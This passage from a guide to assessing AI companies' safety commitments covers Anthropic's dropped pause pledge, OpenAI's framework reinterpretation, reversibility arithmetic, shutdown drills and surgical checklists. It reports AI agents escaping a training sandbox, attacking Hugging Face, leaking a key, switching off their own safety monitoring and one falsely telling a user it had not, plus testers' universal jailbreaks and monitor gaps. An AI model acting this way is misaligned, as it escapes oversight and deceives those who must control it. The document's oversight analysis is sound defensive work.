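The attorneys general have somewhat more power over OpenAI. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's control or mission, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the change. Senior people from the corporation must be available to meet his office every quarter. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone. But the agreement does not let the attorney general forbid a release himself, so he would have to persuade a judge to do it.

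California sued in that court on 16 November 2026, though under its general laws. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

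A judge's order would bind OpenAI, unlike a test report. But the state filed its case four months after the attack. Courts can move faster in an emergency, but only if someone outside the company knows there is one. In July, OpenAI itself took about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

The European Commission has the most direct power to stop a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the European Union's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents from a company and evaluate the model itself. It can also require the company to reduce any serious risk the Commission finds, and to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

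A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the maximum is about eleven days' revenue. An executive who expected to earn more than that by keeping a model on sale might be tempted to pay the fine, although openly defying a regulator would harm the company in other ways.

The Commission does not license these models in advance, so a release goes ahead if the Commission does nothing. It has to learn of a danger, gather evidence and act while the model is already in use. An order to withdraw the model can still prevent later harm in Europe, unless the company has already published the model's files.

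## Fourth step: test what can be undone

An assessor asks two questions about reversibility. The first is whether the people a measure binds can withdraw it. Even a committee with every power it needs to enforce a rule can lose that rule if the company can repeal it. The second is whether the harm can still be undone when the measure takes effect, since a rule may stay in force but act only after the damage is done.

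A measure must be able to stop harm, and it must be hard to withdraw. Suppose a company publishes its model's files and signs an unbreakable contract to watch for misuse. If it finds misuse, it cannot recall the files. A filter that blocks dangerous answers within a second can stop harm, but it still fails if an executive can switch it off on the morning of a launch.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

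An assessor needs to know who can amend the rule, how much notice they must give and what they would lose by amending it. The assessor should also ask whether those people could get the same result by reinterpreting the rule.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a promise to pause training if the company's models outgrew its safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, in which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made a more specific commitment about ASL-3, a security standard meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model's files. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed this standard, the policy said, "we will pause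 training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that pledge. It recommends safeguards for the whole industry but says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Provision | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop or delay | When a model in training needs the ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic has not met it | When Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case for safety, or when all its close rivals have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
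| If rivals are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic makes no promise to delay |
| Who can amend the policy | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an outside trust | The same |
| Notice to the public | Before a change takes effect | On or before the day a change takes effect |

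Both of the new promises to delay concern models that could double the pace of AI progress. Neither applies when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is when it would be under the most pressure to skip a safeguard. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promises to keep its existing protections against known biological and chemical weapons whatever its rivals do, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

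Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had become less interested in regulation. Finally, one company might not be able to build the safeguards for the most capable models alone. Anthropic cited a RAND research report that described the highest level of security for model files as "currently not possible". The company could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argued that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

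Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, pointed out in his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise it. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

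Anthropic seems to have followed its own procedure for amendments, so the critics' case rests mainly on what its staff led people to expect. An assessor could have seen the weakness in 2025, because the policy let the board change any part of it without anyone else's consent, and a footnote said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The pause pledge was therefore weakest against competition, which Anthropic later gave as a reason for dropping it. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports a similar escape clause in OpenAI's framework.

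Amendments can also strengthen a policy. Anthropic (2026) lists three further versions in the three months after 3.0. One let the trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Another clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit, but this does not replace the old pledge, because every company has that freedom.

### Changing a rule by reading it differently

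On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards the company's own framework required.

The dispute is about one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cyber capability, the column of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. This protection is required for "large-scale internal deployment", or heavy use by OpenAI's own staff. The neighbouring column of risks includes the risk that a model could escape OpenAI's controls if it combined cyber skill with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

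OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, calls this wording "ambiguous". OpenAI says it meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that it has no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, the critic of OpenAI's nonprofit oversight, who wrote, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

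The text supports the Midas Project, though not decisively, because the column of required safeguards has no condition about autonomy. But the safeguards against misalignment are presumably meant to address the risk described beside them, and that risk depends on autonomy.

A further problem with OpenAI's reading is that it excuses the company only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, which OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to measure. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and it assumed that the model lacked autonomy because the tests had not shown any. This assumption spared the company from having to meet the stricter standard. OpenAI treated a similar uncertainty about cyber capability in the opposite way, assuming that the model had High capability because it could not rule this out. The company was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only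 after the fact, and it said that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

To change the framework openly, OpenAI would have had to publish a new version that people could compare with the old one. Instead, it explained its reading of the framework in a note near the end of a long technical report, on the day it released the model that benefited from that reading. It promised clearer wording in future versions, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version that August.

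Gallagher describes a plainer case in the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that losing control may be a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

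Companies usually decide for themselves what an unclear passage in their policy means. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, the chief executive or the responsible officer decided. An assessor should look for an interpreter who does not gain from the release, and for a rule that the meaning must be settled before the release.

### Withdrawing the people behind a measure

A company can also reorganise the people who carry out its framework without changing its text. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face.

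*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin acknowledged that her outlet should have sought OpenAI's comment before publishing. OpenAI's account and the Financial Times's differ on whether there is still a team, but Constantin noted that both have senior staff in charge of separate subjects.

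The reorganisation may have done no harm. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and specialists who sit with the engineers may hear about problems sooner. Constantin worried that no single team now had a complete view, and Jain's position partly addresses this if she has the time and staff to assemble one. Whether the work still gets done matters more than what it is called, so an assessor could ask who now writes the combined assessment of a new model, how many hours they have for it, and whether any test stopped during the change. The same questions would have been useful after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024.

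### What California's law adds

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them change those frameworks. Under the law (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), a company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

The law therefore makes it hard for a company to drop a commitment in secret, but the company can still drop it. It can also act on the new rule for up to a month before the public sees it. Under the section, a framework must cover subjects such as thresholds, safeguards and the security of model files, but the section does not set how strict the company must be on most of them. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that this was a low standard, because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, follow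 it, and be honest about it.

The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. The exception could help a company that misread its own ambiguous framework and then told the public it had complied. But it covers only statements, so it is not an obvious defence for failing to comply.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was approaching revenue of $20 billion a year in early 2026, a rate at which it would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A public finding that a company broke its safety rules could damage it more than the fine. Enforcement is still uncertain.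 California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny that he was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex, and the state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on its general laws.

An assessor also has to find out which document the law covers. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it sets levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework for its regulatory obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A company may therefore make its detailed promises in a document the law doesn't enforce. The company would still break the law if it misled the public in either document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

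### The case for rules that can change

A rule that nobody can change may protect against the wrong thing. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this led staff to spend time on frequent testing that they could have spent improving the tests, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. The first policy also required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. Anthropic later concluded that the level of ability it had chosen did not warrant those safeguards. If it had kept both rules, it would have followed them faithfully but put its effort in the wrong place, a problem known as means-ends decoupling.

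A rule that demands a large sacrifice can also distort the tests that trigger it. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that the old pause pledge created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if a positive result would halt a company while its rivals carried on, its staff have a strong reason to find the result inconclusive. A milder rule that people apply honestly could then prevent more harm than a stricter one.

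These are good reasons to allow revision, but they do not show that the company alone should judge it. A company will notice a rule's flaws most readily when the rule is about to work against its interests. When Anthropic extended its testing interval, for example, it also disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late. The longer interval may well have been better, but it also made the company's next deadline easier to meet. Outside testers would be another answer to Karnofsky's problem, because they would not lose anything from a pause.

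A rule that can be revised still has some force if it is easier to tighten than to loosen. A company could let its executives add a safeguard the same day, but require an outside body's consent to remove one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats both kinds of change alike, and the company only consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust about them.

How quickly a rule can be weakened also matters. Suppose a company must wait 90 days before a weaker rule takes effect, and the old rule still covers every model already in training. Its executives could not weaken the rule to rescue a launch due in two weeks. They could still fix a bad rule for the next model, and critics would have time to object.

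Writing down what each rule is for also helps. If a rule is "test every three months, so that no model gains a dangerous ability unnoticed", anyone who wants a six-month interval has to explain why six months would be enough. People can also use the stated purpose to settle some disputes about wording. In other disputes, the company could follow the stricter reading until someone independent decides.

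All this slows change, and sometimes a rule is dangerous, as when it delays an urgent security repair. An emergency exception can deal with that, provided it expires after a few weeks and the company publishes its reasons for using it. Without an expiry date, an executive could use the exception to make a permanent change without outside consent.

### Whether the harm can still be undone

The second question concerns the world outside the company. When tracing the path to a harm, an assessor asks whether a measure would act before the harm is complete. Many harms build up over time, so a late measure may still prevent some of the damage.

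Let s be the chance that the measure acts, and r the share of the loss that people can still avoid when it does. If the harm would cost L with no measure in place, the expected loss with the measure is

(1 − s) × L + s × (1 − r) × L = L × (1 − s × r)

The measure therefore removes a share s × r of the expected loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's monitoring detects a dangerous use of its model and triggers a response nine times in ten. If the company hosts the model on its own computers, it can switch off the dangerous function and still avoid 80 per cent of the loss. If it has published the model's files, it can warn the authorities and stop offering the download, but people keep the copies they have, so perhaps 5 per cent of the loss is still avoidable.

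| Model | s | r | Share of expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 0.9 | 0.8 | 72% |
| Hosted, with weaker monitoring | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Downloadable | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| Downloadable, with perfect monitoring | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |

Better monitoring cannot raise the share of the loss removed above r. With these numbers, a monitor on the hosted model that worked 6 per cent of the time would remove more of the loss than a 90 per cent monitor on the downloadable one. Publishing the files of a model that can do little damage may still be sensible, because 95 per cent of a very small loss is very small.

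The 72 per cent figure holds only if the measure is still in force when the danger arrives. If there is an even chance that the company will have dropped or reinterpreted it by then, the figure falls to 36 per cent.

The value of r depends on how quickly the damage builds up. If a fraud drains money evenly over ten days, a bank that stops it after two days saves 80 per cent of the money, and after nine days only 10 per cent. Harms from advanced AI may be much harder to reduce once they begin. One criterion in OpenAI's framework for choosing which dangers to track most closely is that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable" once it occurs. For such harms, r is close to zero from the moment the weapon is released or the attack succeeds, so a measure has to act earlier, while the customer is still asking questions or the model is still probing a network.

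OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.3-Codex depended partly on a judgement of this kind. It had asked testers to defeat one of the model's filters, and they found six universal jailbreaks that worked on all six dangerous requests they tried. OpenAI decided these need not block the release and said it would fix them later. It accepted the risk of further jailbreaks partly because it could still detect people who used them and restrict their accounts.

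That is a reasonable argument for a cyberattack that takes weeks of work, since a ban in the first week cuts off most of the help. According to OpenAI's analysis, serious cyber risk comes more from long campaigns than from single actions. The argument is much weaker if one answer is enough to do the damage. OpenAI also warned that false alarms could delay the detection of real attackers, which would lower r even if OpenAI eventually caught them all.

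### Releasing a model in stages

A company usually knows least about a model's dangers on the day it releases it, so it makes sense to begin with the steps that are easiest to reverse and leave the irreversible ones until last. A company might offer a hosted model to a small group, then to all its customers, then allow it to use more powerful tools, and publish the model's files only at the end, if at all. OpenAI did part of this with its Codex coding service. At first, the online version had no internet access while it worked. OpenAI later let users choose which sites it could reach for each project, and could withdraw that option.

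Suppose a flaw takes 30 days to discover, and the damage is proportional to the number of people using the model. If the company starts with 10,000 users instead of a million, the damage over those 30 days is 1 per cent as large. The company can then repair the flaw before more people use the model.

A first stage without incidents is weak evidence about rare dangers, however. If one user in a million would try to build a weapon, a random group of 10,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person. The chance is even lower for a group of trusted customers. The company would need to hire people to attack the model during this stage, because its early users probably will not.

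The stages also need conditions for going back. If no result would change the dates, the company has only released the model more slowly. Going back also becomes harder at each stage. A hospital that has built its booking system around a model will object when the company withdraws it, and a company that could switch the model off in an hour may spend a week deciding whether to. An assessor should therefore estimate r from the time the company would really take, including time spent arguing with customers.

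## Fifth step: test the measure in operation

An assessor can do most of the first four steps with documents and interviews. But a measure can have all its parts in place and still fail because they do not work together. On 20 September 2026 OpenAI had monitoring software, a reviewer to receive its alerts and a mechanism that should have ended a training run automatically. The reviewer acknowledged an alert from the software within minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

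### The timeline of 20 September

That Sunday, an AI agent in training was trying to work out who had written a blog post. It was not supposed to have internet access, but it reached a public chatbot and asked for help. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it announced tighter security in August.

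News reports disagree slightly about the delays. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* says the alert came "within 15 minutes" and was acknowledged three minutes later. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, says the alert came at about 12 minutes. The clock times in OpenAI's own report, as given in *Durum ciddi* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, support Stan's figure.

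| Event | Clock time | Minutes since the first outside reply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets its first reply from outside | 09:50 | 0 |
| The monitoring software raises a top-priority alert | 10:02 | 12 |
| A reviewer acknowledges the alert | 10:05 | 15 |
| Staff end the run by hand | 12:34 | 164 |

The 15 minutes therefore end at the acknowledgement. "Two and a half hours" is about right whether counted from the alert (152 minutes) or the acknowledgement (149 minutes). The whole response, from the agent's first success to the end of the run, took 2 hours and 44 minutes.

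Noticing the escape took far less time than stopping the run. About nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert, so even an instant alert would have saved only 12 minutes. The four clock times do not show what happened in the other 149. If staff were deciding what to do, the remedy is a firmer rule. If they were looking for someone who could end the run, more people need the authority to do so. If they assumed that it had already ended, they need a display that shows whether a run is still going.

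OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded", according to the company's report, quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The first assumption was wrong. The second held that morning, but detecting the agent did not stop it. OpenAI warns its own customers on its documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* that setting up an alert does not turn on automatic stopping.

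The monitoring also worked better that morning than on some other occasions. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that the software had not given all of them the expected severity. Sometimes the software took an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it had not got out. Twelve minutes is the detection time for a case in which the monitoring worked, and the average is probably longer, since OpenAI took about a week to notice July's attack on Hugging Face.

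### Harms that a slow response would miss

The agent did little damage on 20 September. It sent the chatbot 18 more questions and never identified the blogger. The same response might have been far too slow to stop a different harm.

Suppose an agent is copying one terabyte of a model's files to a computer outside the company. At one gigabit per second, this takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes, so a stop after 2 hours and 44 minutes comes half an hour too late. If the alert had triggered an automatic stop after 12 minutes, the agent would have copied only 9 per cent of the files.

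| Harm (invented durations) | Time to complete | Stop after 12 minutes | Stop after 164 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a password | 1 minute | Too late | Too late |
| Copying a model's files over a fast connection | 2 hours 13 minutes | In time | Too late |
| Copying them at a tenth of that speed | 22 hours | In time | In time |
| Working through a company's network | 3 days | In time | In time |

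Something like the first case has already happened. DonanımHaber reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model published a researcher's access key for the software site GitHub. An alert could have prevented this only if it arrived before the model posted the key. The owner of a key can still cancel it afterwards, which limits the loss.

### How to run a drill

If the automatic stop was faulty before 20 September, a drill could have exposed the fault before a real agent did. To run a drill, a company stages a harmless version of a harm whose path it has already traced. For example, a company worried about agents escaping from a test environment can set up its own server outside that environment and have a scripted agent send meaningless messages to the server.

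Before the drill, the organisers write down the longest delay that would still prevent the harm. Without that limit, they could call almost any result a success afterwards. For the fast copying in the table, stopping the agent after two hours would only just prevent a complete copy, and the agent would already have 90 per cent of the files. A cautious company would set the limit at a few minutes.

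The people on duty should not know when the drill will happen. If they did, they would watch their screens more closely than usual. They should know that the company holds drills and that they must treat every alert as real until an organiser tells them otherwise. The organisers need a way to call off the drill, and a way to tell the scripted agent from a real one in case a real incident begins during the drill.

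A drill that surprises everyone is a bad idea where a mistaken response could hurt someone. If stopping a model would also shut down a hospital's booking system, the company can warn the hospital in advance or hold the drill on a separate copy of the system. It can still avoid telling the reviewers when the drill will happen.

The organisers record when each stage happens:

| Moment to record | What the delay before it can reveal |
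|---|---|
| The staged failure begins | (the clock starts here) |
| The software raises an alert | Whether the monitoring covers this kind of failure |
| A person acknowledges the alert | Whether alerts reach someone who is awake and at work |
| Someone orders a stop | Whether that person has the authority and is willing to use it |
| Staff or software send the stop command | Whether the controls are easy to find and use |
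| The activity ends | Whether the command reached every part of the system |

The last time should come from outside the system that the company is testing. In this example, the organisers note when the messages stop reaching their server. If the control panel shows that the run has ended but messages keep arriving, the measure has failed.

In some drills the organisers should disable a part on purpose. They can switch off the automatic stop to measure how long the manual one takes, which OpenAI found out during a real escape. Silencing the main detector shows whether anything else would detect the activity. On 20 September there was no second detector to rely on, because the one that should have caught this kind of activity did not cover the agent's training environment, according to DonanımHaber.

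A company also has to repeat its drills when its systems change. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two cases from October 2026. A staff member had asked one agent to create some evaluation tasks without sending messages about them, and the agent took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, another agent removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, then told the user that it had not. Even perfect drills in September would not have revealed either change. DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI has begun to test its chain of alerts, but how much the company learns will depend on how often and how realistically it runs those tests.

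### How many drills are enough

Suppose that a measure fails in a fraction p of emergencies. If a company runs n independent drills, the chance that the measure succeeds in all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is fairly large, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the rule of three.

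| Drills without a failure | Upper limit by the 3/n rule | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

A measure that fails almost one time in ten could pass 30 drills in a row with a little luck. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1 per cent, a company needs about 300 drills without a failure, which would take nearly six years at one a week. The true rate may be far below the limit, but the company cannot establish that from the drills alone.

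A few drills are still useful because they quickly expose a badly broken measure. One that fails half the time has only a 3 per cent chance of passing five drills in a row. Any failure has to stay in the record. One failure in 30 drills raises the upper limit on the measure's failure rate from about 10 per cent to 15 per cent, so a company that drops the failure as a "technical problem" will report the wrong figure. If the company repairs the fault, it is then testing a different measure and should start a new count.

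Testing the parts separately makes it easier to run large numbers of tests. A program can send hundreds of dummy alerts to an automatic stop overnight, while every drill with people interrupts their work. But two parts can each work while the connection between them is broken. On 20 September the alert went out and the run did not stop, so either the stop or its connection to the alert may have been broken. Some drills therefore have to cover the whole sequence, from the staged failure to the confirmed end of the activity.

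### Why rehearsed drills prove less

The 3/n rule applies only if the drills are independent and resemble the emergencies in which the measure will be used. Rehearsed drills usually meet neither condition.

Imagine a company whose stop always works during a 40-hour working week and never works at any other time, because the only engineer who can end a run has gone home. Those 40 hours are 24 per cent of the week. If emergencies come at random times, the stop will fail in 76 per cent of them. Yet 30 drills on weekday mornings will all succeed, and the rule will put the failure rate at no more than 10 per cent. (The September escape happened on a Sunday, although this may have had nothing to do with the delay.)

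Warning staff about a test also makes the result less informative, because the right engineer will be at her desk and someone may check that the automatic stop is switched on. Repeating the same scenario teaches staff to recognise it, so the company learns little from the thirtieth success that it hadn't learned from the first few.

Rehearsals are still a good way to teach people what to do. A company can announce its first drills for that purpose, then count as tests only later ones that vary the hour, the staff and the kind of failure. It also needs to make the staged misbehaviour realistic. A scripted agent may be clumsier than a real one and so easier to catch, and a real model that recognises the test may behave differently. Replaying records of past incidents would help with both problems, but only for dangers the company has already met.

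### California's shutdown proposal

In November 2026, four experts appointed by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state require developers of large AI systems to show they can shut their models down in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they also wanted state officials to be able to order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Newsom had already ordered officials in September to advance a "kill switch" for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works, according to Stan. The panel's proposals need legislation before they can bind any company.

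The law's effect would depend largely on what the state accepted as a demonstration. A company could switch off one model in front of officials on an agreed morning. OpenAI would probably have passed such a test before 20 September, since its staff were able to end the run by hand once they acted. To catch the weakness that mattered that day, the law would have to set a time limit, let someone outside the company choose when to run the test, and cover models in training as well as those on sale.

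The demonstration would also have to show that the model had stopped everywhere. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that experts doubt one switch would be enough, because large models run across data centres built to keep working when a part fails, and the developer may not control all of them. Switching off an entire public service to test this would be expensive and could harm customers. An inspector could instead test a few sites chosen at random, or test a new model before many people depend on it.

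### One checklist, two results

Drills suit measures that are used in an emergency. For routines that people carry out every day, researchers can compare outcomes before and after the routine is introduced. Two studies of the surgical safety checklist made this comparison and reached very different results.

The World Health Organization introduced the checklist in 2008. A surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team checks, for example, who the patient is, which operation they need and whether any sponges are missing.

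Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. They recorded patients' outcomes before the hospitals adopted it, helped local teams introduce it, and then recorded outcomes for a second group of patients. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied what happened when almost the whole province adopted it under government pressure. They used health records to compare the three months before each hospital adopted it with the three months after, and adjusted for differences between the patients.

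| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Death rate before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complication rate before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Statistically significant fall in deaths | Yes | No |

The checklist may still have had an effect in Ontario, because the margin of error ran from a fall of about 20 per cent in the odds of death to a rise of 3 per cent. But the result rules out a fall of nearly half, like the one in the first study.

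One explanation is that many teams in Ontario did not really use the checklist. Hospitals had to report how often they completed it and reported very high rates, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is already at work. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape favoured this explanation in *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial alongside the Ontario study. He also thought three months was too short for hospitals to learn to use the checklist properly. The eight hospitals in the first study had volunteered and had a research team helping them.

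The first study's estimate of the benefit may also have been too high. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes, or from staff taking more care because researchers were collecting data. The estimate was based on few deaths, about 56 before the checklist was introduced and 32 after. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. In the first study's four richer hospitals, the death rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been due to chance.

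These explanations can all be partly true. If Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks, the failure was policy-practice decoupling, and better training might have fixed it. If they did the checks properly and few patients benefited, it was means-ends decoupling, and more training would have helped little. Completion rates would have been high in both cases, so nobody could tell from them which had happened.

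To find out which is happening, an assessor has to watch people at work or give them an error to catch. Suppose an AI company's release committee works through a checklist before every launch. With the chair's agreement, the assessor could slip in a test result from the wrong version of the model and see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the chair reveals the error before the committee votes.

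## Sixth step: read the record of past decisions

Staff who end a staged incident within minutes might still hesitate to stop a real launch, because the company has very little to lose in a drill. An assessor therefore also looks for times when a safety measure made the company give up something it wanted, such as a launch date, a large customer or a month of training.

### What a costly decision shows

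Almost every AI company says it takes safety seriously, whether or not its safety committee has any power, so the statement does not help an outsider tell which committees do. Cancelled launches are more informative, because a company with a powerless committee would probably cancel fewer.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much more informative it is:

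odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the body has stop authority) / P(evidence if it has none)

Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a company's safety body, such as a release committee, has stop authority. Suppose also that, over a few years, 60 per cent of companies whose body has this authority halt a release, compared with 30 per cent of companies whose body lacks it (both figures are invented). If the company has halted a release in that time, the odds double from 1:1 to 2:1, and the probability that its safety body has stop authority rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

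Companies with a powerless body still halt releases when their managers want to. The model may be unreliable, the lawyers may fear a lawsuit, or the chief executive may be cautious. A halt that management opposed is much harder to explain this way. If such halts occur in 20 per cent of companies whose body has real authority and 1 per cent of the others (perhaps because staff threatened to resign), finding one multiplies the odds that the body has real authority by 20 and raises the probability to 95 per cent.

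| What the assessor finds | Companies with stop authority | Companies without it | Probability of stop authority, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that safety comes first | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| A halted release | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| No halted release | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| A halt over management's objection | 20% | 1% | 95% |
| No halt over management's objection | 80% | 99% | 45% |

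Having no record of such a conflict counts only slightly against a company, because in this example most bodies with real power never have to use it against management's wishes.

The 95 per cent figure depends heavily on the 1 per cent, whose true value nobody knows. If powerless bodies got their way against management in 5 per cent of companies, the probability would be 80 per cent. The result also depends on the starting estimate. An assessor who began by thinking that only one body in ten had real authority would end at 69 per cent after a halt over management's objection, and at 18 per cent after an ordinary halt.

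Several halts are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Two ordinary halts would then raise the odds to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent. But if the same worried chief executive ordered both after the same accident, the second adds almost no evidence.

A very expensive halt shows that whoever made the decision was willing to pay for safety, but it may reveal little about who holds the power. A cautious chief executive can cancel a launch that the safety committee never discussed, and the company is safer while she runs it. If her successor cares less about safety, the committee may be unable to stop him.

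When a company halts something, outsiders seldom learn whether management objected, because everyone involved has a reason to present the decision as unanimous. Companies also have more reason to announce halts than overridden objections. Suppose a committee objects to ten releases, and the executives accept three of the objections and override seven. If the company announces only the three halts, the committee looks powerful. An assessor inside the company can ask for all ten cases, including the date of each objection, who made the decision and the reasons they gave.

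### OpenAI's two pauses and a withheld model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

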